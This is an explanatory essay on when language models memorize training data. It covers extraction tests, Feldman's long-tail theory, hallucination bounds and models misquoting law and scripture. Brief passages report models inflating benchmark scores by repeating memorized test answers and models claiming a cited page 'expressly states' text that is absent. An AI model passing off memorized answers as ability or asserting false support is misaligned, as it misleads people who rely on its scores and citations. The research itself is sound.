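# When language models should memorize their training data, and when training should prevent it

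## What memorization is and who wants it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of writing that includes web pages, books and software code. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, the usual format of a letter, and which words tend to go together. But it can also retain particular passages or facts closely enough to repeat them, which researchers call memorization. Developers try both to encourage memorization and to prevent it, often in the same model.

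Suppose a chatbot without web search receives seven requests. A schoolchild asks for the capital of Kazakhstan. She needs the right name, in any wording, and answering her harms nobody. But Kazakhstan renamed the city in 2019 and restored the old name in 2022, so a model that remembers pages from between those years may mislead her. A nurse asks for a drug dose. The figure has to be exact and current, because a slightly wrong or outdated dose harms the patient. A student asks for every word of a Shakespeare sonnet, which is out of copyright, so reproducing it loses nobody a sale. A programmer asks for the text of an open-source software licence. He also needs the exact words, since a changed clause may change the legal terms, and the licence's drafters want others to copy it.

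The other requests can do harm. Someone who asks for a private person's home address may be an old friend or a stalker, and the risk falls on the resident, who took no part in the conversation. A reader asks for a chapter of a current novel, which saves him the price of the book at the expense of its author and publisher. A reviewer who needs to quote two sentences of that chapter accurately has a better claim. A developer gives the chatbot a question from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and the chatbot repeats an answer it memorized from a copy of the test on the web. This raises the model's score and misleads everyone who later uses that score to choose a model.

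Ordinary training does not distinguish what a model should memorize from what it should not. An address and a capital city are both short facts attached to a name, and a sonnet and a chapter are both long strings of words. In their survey *SoK*, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example of an emergency service's phone number, which a model should know even though it has the same form as a private number.

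### How a model comes to hold a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model consists of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it uses these weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

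The weights get their values mainly in pretraining. The training program goes through the documents, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The standard training objective, the rule that scores these predictions, rewards predicting the exact continuation of every document, whether the next words are a line of verse or a street number.

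Next comes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on sample prompts and good answers. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which ratings of the model's answers guide further adjustments. These stages turn a program that continues documents into an assistant that replies to people. Models can memorize specific examples in these stages too, which matters because the data may include users' conversations. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of code-writing models that still remembered most of the examples they had memorized in fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, but showed little sign of memorizing the reinforcement-learning data.

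Nothing in this process files a document away where someone could later find it. Even the people who build a model generally cannot point to the weights that hold a given passage. What they can do is compute how probable the model makes it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the prompt and all the tokens before it:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

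The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every token has a probability of 90%. A 50-token passage then has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage about 0.0027%. If each token has a probability of 99% instead, the 50-token passage has a probability of about 60%. A long passage is therefore likely to come out whole only if almost every token has a probability close to 100%. This does happen with some text, such as one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model gave the quotation's continuation a probability of about 35%, so someone who entered the opening would need fewer than three tries on average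 to get the exact words that follow.

The number of tries matters because most chatbots choose each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. With the same weights, a program can instead always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and it will then normally give the same answer to the same prompt.

### Memorization, recall, extraction, regurgitation

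Lemley and Cooper loosely describe memorization as unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. High probability alone doesn't show memorization, because any competent model will continue "one, two, three, four" correctly, and will do the same for lists that appear nowhere in its training data. Memorization is the storing of specific training content, shown by a probability higher than general predictability can explain. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that to establish this, researchers need to run the same test on similar text from outside the training data and compare the results.

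Verbatim memorization means storing exact wording, which is what the student and the programmer need. "Near-verbatim" allows for small differences such as a comma or an American spelling. Factual recall, which the schoolchild and the nurse need, means stating a fact correctly from the weights, in any wording. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge, uses the term "factual memorization" for much the same thing and tests for it with questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents.

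An address is harder to classify, because a model can leak it without copying any sentence from its training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the training data state John Smith's phone number. The model later writes a new sentence about someone calling John Smith and entering that number into a phone. A search for copied sentences would miss this leak.

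Memorization is a lasting property of a trained model, while extraction and regurgitation are events in which the model outputs memorized text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes the two events by the user's purpose. In extraction, a user deliberately prompts the model to get memorized training text out of it. Regurgitation is any reproduction of such text in an output, whether or not the user wanted it. A model that has memorized the novel's chapter contains it even if nobody ever asks for it, and a failed attempt at extraction does not prove that the chapter is absent.

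Cooper and Grimmelmann also use an example to show where memorization ends. An image generator produced a recognizable Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Regardless of its status under copyright law, this is not memorization in the technical sense, because no such picture existed to copy. The model had combined things it represented separately, which researchers call generalization.

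### Kinds of memorized content

Most technical work on memorization deals with exact wording. Hartmann and colleagues took a wider view and listed six kinds of content that a model may memorize, each with uses and dangers. The table gives a selection from their list.

| Content | Use | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | Quoting accurately | Leaks of private or proprietary documents; copied works |
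| Facts | Answering questions | Leaks of personal details or passwords; old facts that override new information in the prompt |
| Ideas and algorithms | Carrying out standard procedures | Harmful ideas; leaks of unpublished inventions |
| Writing styles | Writing in a requested manner | Abusive language; impersonation; unmasking of anonymous authors |
| Distributional properties, such as the share of documents written by women | Necessary for learning at all | Clues about who supplied or labelled the data |
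| Alignment goals, the rules of conduct that a developer trains into the model | Following instructions, refusing harmful requests | Clues to weak spots in the safety training; exposure of the opinions of the people who rated answers |

All seven requests fall under the table's first two rows. The last row matters to anyone who wants models to memorize as little as possible, because a model can hardly refuse a dangerous request unless training has left the rule in its weights. Hartmann and colleagues want models to keep such goals but forget the individual people whose ratings were used to teach those goals.

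The list stretches the meaning of "memorization". Hartmann and colleagues define it roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and they admit that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. Reproducing verbatim text counts as memorization wherever the line is drawn. Imitating a style is less clearly memorization, because no single document contains a style in the way it contains a sentence, so a model needs some generalization from many examples. Text, facts and rules of conduct matter most in the dispute over when models should memorize.

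Satvaty and colleagues instead classify memorization by whether it is desirable. They count as desirable the memorization of factual knowledge, language patterns, alignment goals, and traces that let an auditor check what a developer trained on. They count as undesirable privacy leaks, exposed passwords, copyright violations, bias, inflated benchmark scores, and wrong answers drawn from outdated material. They concede that many of these labels depend on whether the person judging is a developer, a user, a copyright holder, or someone the data describes. In auditing, for example, if a woman can find out that her address was in the training data by getting the model to produce it, a stranger can get her address the same way.

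Satvaty and colleagues write that memorization, even where useful, "always carries an undesirable risk". That seems too strong for a sonnet, whose wording is fixed. It is fairer for facts that can go out of date, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, which changed in 2019 and again in 2022.

### The prefix test and the early findings

Researchers usually look for verbatim memorization with the prefix test. They give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this test for the first large measurements, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. In their example, a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives the first four words and its most probable continuation is the number, the number counts as extractable with four words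 of context.

In the experiments, the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly, about 25 words of English, under greedy decoding. The main subjects were the GPT-Neo models, which came in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public text collection called The Pile. Testing all of The Pile would have taken one processor more than 30 years, so Carlini and colleagues drew a sample of roughly 500,000 sequences and deliberately filled it with long and often-repeated ones. The percentages that follow describe trends in that sample and are a poor guide to how much of an average document a model holds.

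The share of sequences a model reproduced rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Bigger models also predict text better in general, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether that explained the increase by running the same prompts through GPT-2, an older family trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so much of the difference had to come from memorization.

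The models also rarely reproduced sequences that occurred only a few times in the training data, but did so far more often for sequences that occurred hundreds of times. The texts that models of every size had memorized included code snippets and open-source licences, so the programmer's request was probably the easiest of the seven to meet even then.

Prompt length also had a large effect. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The longer prompts brought out more of what the weights already held. Carlini and colleagues saw that this makes extraction harder for an outsider who lacks the original document, but also means that an auditor without it will miss much of what the model has memorized.

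When Carlini and colleagues repeated the work on other models, larger models again reproduced more text, but the other results were less consistent. In T5, a Google model family trained to fill in gaps in text, sequences repeated about 140 times were easier to reproduce than some repeated more often, apparently because many of them were mostly blank space. OPT, a Meta family trained on a partly different collection with duplicates removed, reproduced so little of The Pile that its 66-billion-parameter model scored below the smallest GPT-Neo. This may be because OPT's training data was cleaner or merely because it was different, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which.

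These measurements come from small models from several years ago, and the percentages do not carry over to current models. The trends have held up better. Xiong and colleagues cite later studies that confirm the effect of model size and link repetition to memorization. The test for memorization has also needed correction. The Stanford AI Lab describes a model that perfectly completed a string of medical abbreviations that had appeared only once in its training data. This looked like memorization from a single exposure until researchers found that a copy of the model saved before that appearance could also complete the string.

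### Where a developer can intervene

A developer who wants a model to memorize the sonnet but not the address can intervene at four points. Before training, the developer can leave a document out of the data or remove its repeated copies. During training, they can change the objective so that the model is less likely to memorize exact wording. After training, they can adjust the weights to try to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data, which researchers call unlearning. When the model is in use, they can filter its output to block passages that match protected or private material. This filter is only reliably in place while the developer runs the service, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the filter.

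## The case that accurate models must memorize

Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, memorize a great deal of their training data. Image classifiers typically label 95 to 100% of their training images correctly, even when they label only 50 to 80% of new ones correctly. They can also reach over 90% accuracy on training images that researchers labeled at random, which is possible only by memorizing the labels. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on many kinds of data a program cannot reach the best possible accuracy without memorizing. Machine-learning courses, by contrast, have usually taught memorization as the opposite of learning, because a program that only stores its training examples should do badly on new ones.

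### Feldman's argument about rare examples

Feldman deals with classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "bee" or "bus", and then labels new ones. He gives each training example a memorization score:

score = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

These are probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose a program labels an oddly lit photograph of a bee correctly in 95 of 100 training runs that include it, and in 20 of 100 runs that leave it out. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.75. A typical bee photograph might score 0.01, because the program can learn to identify it from the other bee photographs. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score passes a fixed level, such as 0.5.

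The argument rests on how examples are distributed. A category like "bird" contains many subgroups, such as different species, close-ups, and distant shapes in the sky. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern that statisticians call a long tail. In any training set with a long tail, some subgroups will appear exactly once. Feldman calls these lone examples singletons, and his theorem gives the price of getting them wrong:

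expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons mislabelled)

Here τ₁ (tau-one) is the share of future cases that a subgroup can be expected to supply, given that it appeared once in training.

In the proof, the program's error is a sum over subgroups of each subgroup's share of future cases times the chance that the program mislabels it. These shares are unknown, but in Feldman's model a subgroup's label is unrelated to how common the subgroup is, so the best estimate of its share depends only on how often it appeared in training. For a singleton, that estimate is τ₁. The best possible program correctly labels every subgroup that appeared in training, because the training data contain the right label, and makes its best guess on the rest. Each mislabelled singleton therefore adds τ₁ to the error, and better performance elsewhere cannot make up for it.

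The theorem shows only that the program must label singletons correctly. Doing so requires memorization when the label cannot be predicted from the rest of the data, which is the case Feldman has in mind.

Suppose a program trains on 50,000 photographs with ten equally common labels, and 10,000 of the photographs are singletons. If each singleton's subgroup supplies, on average, one in 100,000 future photographs, those subgroups together supply a tenth of all future photographs. A program that memorizes the 10,000 labels can get that tenth right. Without memorizing them, it would have to guess, would be right one time in ten, and would lose nine percentage points of overall accuracy. With only two equally common labels, guessing would work half the time and the loss would be five points. This calculation assumes that a program with the right label for one photograph will give the same label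 to others like it. Feldman states this assumption and adjusts the loss for how far it holds.

His numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten labels, the best achievable error rate is roughly 15%, and a program that fails to fit the singletons has an error rate about seven points higher.

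Many singletons are useless, and this part of the argument matters most for privacy. Suppose half of the 10,000 singletons come from subgroups that each supply one in 50,000 future photographs, and the other half are outliers that will never recur. The program could ignore the outliers without losing accuracy, but it has seen only one example of each subgroup, so it cannot tell the useful singletons from the outliers. If it ignores half the singletons at random, it loses half of the useful ones and about 4.5 points of accuracy. To be as accurate as possible, it has to memorize the outliers as well.

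The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples. If a singleton has the wrong label, the program's best choice is still to memorize that label, as long as it was more likely to be right than any other. If a mislabelled photograph comes from a common subgroup, the other examples show that the label is wrong, and memorizing it can do harm.

How much accuracy a program loses by ignoring singletons depends on how often rare subgroups occur. The singletons that matter for accuracy come from subgroups that are rare enough to appear once in training but common enough to come up again. Feldman proves that if a dataset contains only very common subgroups and extremely rare ones, a program can ignore every singleton and lose almost no accuracy.

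### Experiments on images and language

Measuring the score directly would mean retraining the model many times for every example, which comes to millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer training runs. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each model was trained on a random 70% of the images, so every image was seen by some models and not by others. They estimated an image's score as the difference in accuracy on that image between these two groups of models.

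About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them and retraining lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, though most of the loss would have occurred with any random third of the data removed.

A second test gives better evidence for the theory. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which memorizing one training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from about 72% to 45%, which accounted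 for nearly all of the overall loss. As the theory predicts, many memorized images helped with one or two similar images and almost nothing else.

Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people collected the images. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and in most of those the two images looked alike but didn't come from the same set of photographs.

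Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the work on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They estimated the scores with a mathematical approximation instead of thousands of training runs. The most memorized reviews were unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, about 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. One praises a film's "tremendous promise" before harshly criticizing it. Removing the most memorized 30% of the reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. In every case the score measured how well the model had memorized a label such as "negative", not whether it could repeat the text.

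### When a program has to store the details too

A label takes little space to store. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs two problems in which a program must store whole examples to be accurate, including details irrelevant to its task.

The first is a simplified version of what language models do. It uses many long strings of zeros and ones, each produced by coin flips and given its own name. In training, the program is given the beginning of a string, cut off at a random point. In the test, it is given the beginning of the same string, cut off at another random point, and must predict the next digit. Because no digit gives any clue to another and the test may stop anywhere, a program that was given a string only once must store all the digits it received, even though any one test requires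 only one of them.

In the second problem, each group of examples has a few fixed features and many random ones, and the program must classify new examples by group. The program cannot distinguish the fixed features from the random ones when it has only one example from a group, so it has to store both.

Brown and colleagues prove that in these problems every sufficiently accurate model, however it was trained, must hold an amount of information proportional to n × d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the length of each. Most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The theorem does not show that anyone could extract the information from the model. To test this, they tried to extract training data from simple classifiers trained on data of the second kind, and recovered on average more than 97% of the content of the singletons.

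A program needs to memorize less when it has more data. Once it has several examples of a group, it can identify the features they share and discard the rest. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to several simpler classification problems and shows that the amount a program must memorize is greatest with only a handful of examples and falls as their number grows.

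### Facts that appear once

In language models, the argument applies most directly to facts. Learning a million people's birthdays does not help a model predict the next person's. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, which a model can work out from a rule. For arbitrary facts, they prove a lower limit on how often a model will hallucinate, or present a false statement as true.

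The argument begins with an estimate of how many facts the training data missed. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this by counting the items that appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher's notebook records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook.

The next ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards probabilities that are accurate in the same sense. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it has not seen, because new text will contain them. But it cannot know which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. So nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods:

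hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

This result holds even if the training data contain no errors. Kalai and Vempala assume the model writes without a prompt and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

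In their example, 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, so a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections lower this minimum. One subtracts about half a percentage point because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Another depends on the number of training examples and subtracts about 1.5 points if there are 100 million, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only one million examples, the second correction grows to about 12 points, and the minimum drops below 8%.

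This bound guarantees hallucinations only about facts that were missing from the training data, and it uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many are missing. It therefore applies even to a model that memorized all its training data. Memorization matters because no rule produces an arbitrary fact, so a model without outside help can state one reliably only if it has stored it. Training that stops the model from storing facts it saw once adds to the facts it can only guess at. Experiments have found that differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can change the trained model, increases false statements.

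Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical pressure for systematic facts, or for facts that training data usually repeat, such as the titles of published articles. Yet language models have been notorious for inventing article titles. Something else must cause those errors, and limited storage may be one cause.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that developers can use the bound to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts in its training data. *Innovation* (2026) shows that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions gives no information once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, and derives further bounds to complement it.

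Real models are also worse at rare facts than an ideal memorizer would be. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced text that had occurred only a few times in their training data, and something similar seems to hold for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for past share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Recall was best for recent years and for the kinds of facts people write about most. Recall of lottery numbers was not reliable for any year. When a fact was less widely covered, the models could often recognize a correct answer that they could not produce. Davidson and colleagues also taught smaller models invented facts and then replaced the answers. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct, which is a problem for facts that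 change, such as the capital of Kazakhstan.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can also avoid hallucination by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A developer can reduce falsehoods by making a model less calibrated, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports doing this deliberately by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well.

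Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average.

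*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates knowledge from guessing. The test, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. An overall score, from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize declining.

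A model can be relatively accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88% and an overall score of only 13. It gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions. If it had declined those questions, it would have scored 54 without knowing any more facts. In summer 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place, with 65% accuracy and a score of 43. The lowest hallucination rate on the same list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with roughly a billion parameters. A model that small has room for comparatively few facts, so its low rate is evidence that it declines questions, not that it knows the answers.

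Artificial Analysis replaced many of the easier questions in October 2026, so newer scores are not comparable with earlier ones. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published in November, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Memorization matters for a model's accuracy. When the test launched, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to its size, a reported three trillion parameters. Anthropic's models led on the overall score because they had low hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in its general index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination 5%. A model that declines to answer is much safer for the nurse who needs a drug dose than one that guesses, but she still won't get the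 dose unless the model has memorized it or can look it up.

### How far the argument reaches

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, and the hallucination bounds concern short facts that a model could state in any wording. None of these results covers long passages, such as a chapter of a novel. A memorized label is useful because it also fits other cases in its subgroup, but the exact wording of a paragraph is useful mainly to someone who wants that paragraph, like the student who asks for a sonnet.

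Brown and colleagues come closer, since their programs must store whole sequences. But those sequences consist of random digits, any of which may be needed later. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, and a reader who has forgotten the words of a chapter can still remember who married whom. Brown and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the subgroups are independent, which they call "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images". They reply that independence makes the proofs easier but isn't what forces a program to memorize. In their view, a program must memorize if its examples mix useful information with irrelevant detail and it cannot separate the two. They expect weaker results to hold without the assumption, but they have not proved this.

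This reply is persuasive for a text like a drug leaflet, where a program trained on the leaflet only once may treat the dose and the batch number as equally important. It is less persuasive for the phrasing of a novel, because a language model is trained on so many sentences that it has ample opportunity to learn which changes of wording preserve the meaning.

The argument also doesn't justify memorizing any particular item. In the worked example, each singleton accounted for a hundred-thousandth of the program's accuracy, so removing 100 home addresses would lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The developer might not consider even that a loss, because she wants the model to withhold the addresses, which counts as an error under the theorem. And although a program that has only its training data can't easily tell useful singletons from useless ones, a developer who recognizes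 a string as somebody's address has other grounds for leaving it out.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. They argue that existing accounts group unusual but valid examples with noise and errors, when a model should keep the valid examples and drop the rest. They also argue that privacy methods that suppress both discard examples the model needs to treat rare groups fairly.

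Feldman's theorem is a much better argument against suppressing all memorization. Feldman and Zhang point out that doing so reduces accuracy mostly for groups with few examples in the training data. A model trained this way might do just as well on questions about a common illness but noticeably worse on questions about a rare one, and its average score would barely change.

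## The case for recalling some texts word for word

Some texts lose much of their use when paraphrased. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo et al., 2026), a collection of questions about Canadian law, includes a statute that bars non-Canadians from buying homes but exempts foreign states that buy "for diplomatic or consular purposes". If a model shortens this to "foreign states are exempt", it drops the condition, and an embassy that relied on the answer might break the law by buying flats to rent out. A reader who asks how a novel ends does not need its exact sentences, so accuracy alone gives a developer little reason to store them.

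The MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences, requires anyone who passes on the software to include the licence's own text, not a summary. US law fixes the wording of the health warning on alcoholic drinks. Programmers can usually accept any version of a piece of code that works, but the table of constants inside an encryption routine has to be reproduced digit for digit.

People value the wording itself in poems, speeches and scripture. Misquoting a speech means attributing words to the speaker that she never said. In the Qur'an, even word order matters. In one verse, the Arabic for "Truth has come" puts the verb before the subject. *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini put the subject first in all three of its attempts to quote the verse. The reordered Arabic is a misquotation, even though it would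 have the same English translation.

The web has many copies of famous texts, so models often do memorize them. Cooper and colleagues found examples while checking their method on books published too late for the models to have memorized them. A few passages still had unusually high probabilities, and these turned out to be quotations, including ones from Deuteronomy in the King James Bible, a 1962 speech by Malcolm X and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

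### How often models misquote

A model may have memorized a text and still misquote it when answering an ordinary question. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six systems built on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters 251 questions in Arabic, and told them to support their answers with quotations from the Qur'an and from hadiths, the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. Experts in Islamic studies marked each quotation as correct or incorrect.

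| System | Verses quoted | Verses correct | Hadiths quoted | Hadiths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Model size does not explain the spread, since ALLaM is the smallest model in the table. It is also one of the models built mainly for Arabic, so it has probably trained on these texts far more often. Llama quoted almost as many verses, but got about 760 of its 797 wrong. Every system did worse on hadiths. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the hadith collections; the Qur'an, by contrast, is short and has a standard text.

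The errors were also hard to repair. Mubarak and colleagues held a contest in which programs had to replace each misquotation with the correct text, or report that no such text existed. The best entry scored 68.2%, but a program that always reported "no such text" would have scored 67.5%, because about two-thirds of the misquotations matched no real verse or hadith. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin's *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* proposes a more cautious check, which compares the verdicts of seven model runs on each quotation and gives no verdict when they disagree too much.

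Newer and larger models do better, though the evidence on scripture is thinner. *Visual Sanad* (2026) showed models images of Qur'anic citations and asked whether they were valid. GPT-4o accepted 14.9% of the invalid ones, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. But spotting a wrong reference is easier than reciting the verse. Bobby Gruenewald, founder of the Bible app YouVersion, told reporters that even the best model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time and that some do so 60% of the time (Christian Today, *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*). Some of those errors may be only a changed comma, which Gruenewald thinks matters in scripture, though a reader would forgive it in most other texts.

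Law offers a better test of current models. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) gave 32 models the names of 200 provisions of German law, such as section 154 of the code for administrative courts, and asked for the exact current text. Half were the provisions that German courts cite most, and half came from sample solutions to practice exams. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the official wording appears in the right order. A paraphrase earns some points, so a score of 90 does not mean that the model reproduced nine in ten provisions exactly.

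On the provisions that courts cite most, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 70, and the best open-weight model, Mistral Large, scored 51. Of the 32 models, 26 scored below 30. On the exam provisions, Claude Opus 5 scored only 75. The best models can now recite much of a well-known code, but a lawyer would still have to check every sentence.

A provision recited from memory can also be out of date. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on all 306 Chinese national statutes in every available version. The best model correctly identified provisions by article number 58.8% of the time. When models also had to name the paragraph, accuracy fell by about two-thirds on average. Common errors included citing repealed versions, mixing in text from other articles, and making small changes that altered the legal meaning. In *LexKairos* (2026), which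 tests how models handle changes in the law, models named the right statute but the wrong version in about 85% of their failures on one task.

Models often invent quotations when they lack the text. Xu, Huo and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, 195 questions about Canadian statutes. With the statute in its prompt, the model produced 57 quotations, about a fifth of which matched nothing in the statute. Without the statute, it produced 184, and 97% matched nothing. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in Islamic law. Models fabricated 50 to 70% of the time on average in two tasks that required precise textual knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a rule, but rarely did so in a harder task that allowed flexible reasoning.

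### Looking the text up instead

These error rates are also an argument against relying on memory at all. A model with a search tool can use retrieval, which means fetching the statute and copying it. In the Canadian test, 67% of Qwen3 4B's quotations were exact when it had the statute, compared with 3% when it did not. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims on the user's own device, made 5 serious errors on 141 claims with retrieval and 20 without it.

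But retrieval may miss the right text. Zubaer and colleagues also asked models to write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases, whose reference answers cite 52 provisions on average. Their best search method found 24% of those provisions when it could return 50 passages. A search may also return the wrong version of a text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues note that several versions of Chinese statutes circulate online without clear dates.

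Even when given the right text, a model may not copy it faithfully. In a small test of ten interviews with the parents of schoolchildren, models had to pick out parents' concerns in the parents' own words. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted the transcript exactly 95% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 47%. The instructions did not demand exact quotation, and ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4's figure to 59%. Ordinary software can avoid copying errors by pasting the passage directly, but something still has to select the right passage.

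Models also don't always consult the source when they should. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a page cited in a legal document doesn't support the claim attached to it. When a model missed a wrong page number, it asserted about two-thirds of the time that the page "expressly states" supporting text that was not there. A model this confident has little reason to run a search. Some users also have no search tool, such as people who run a small model offline on a phone.

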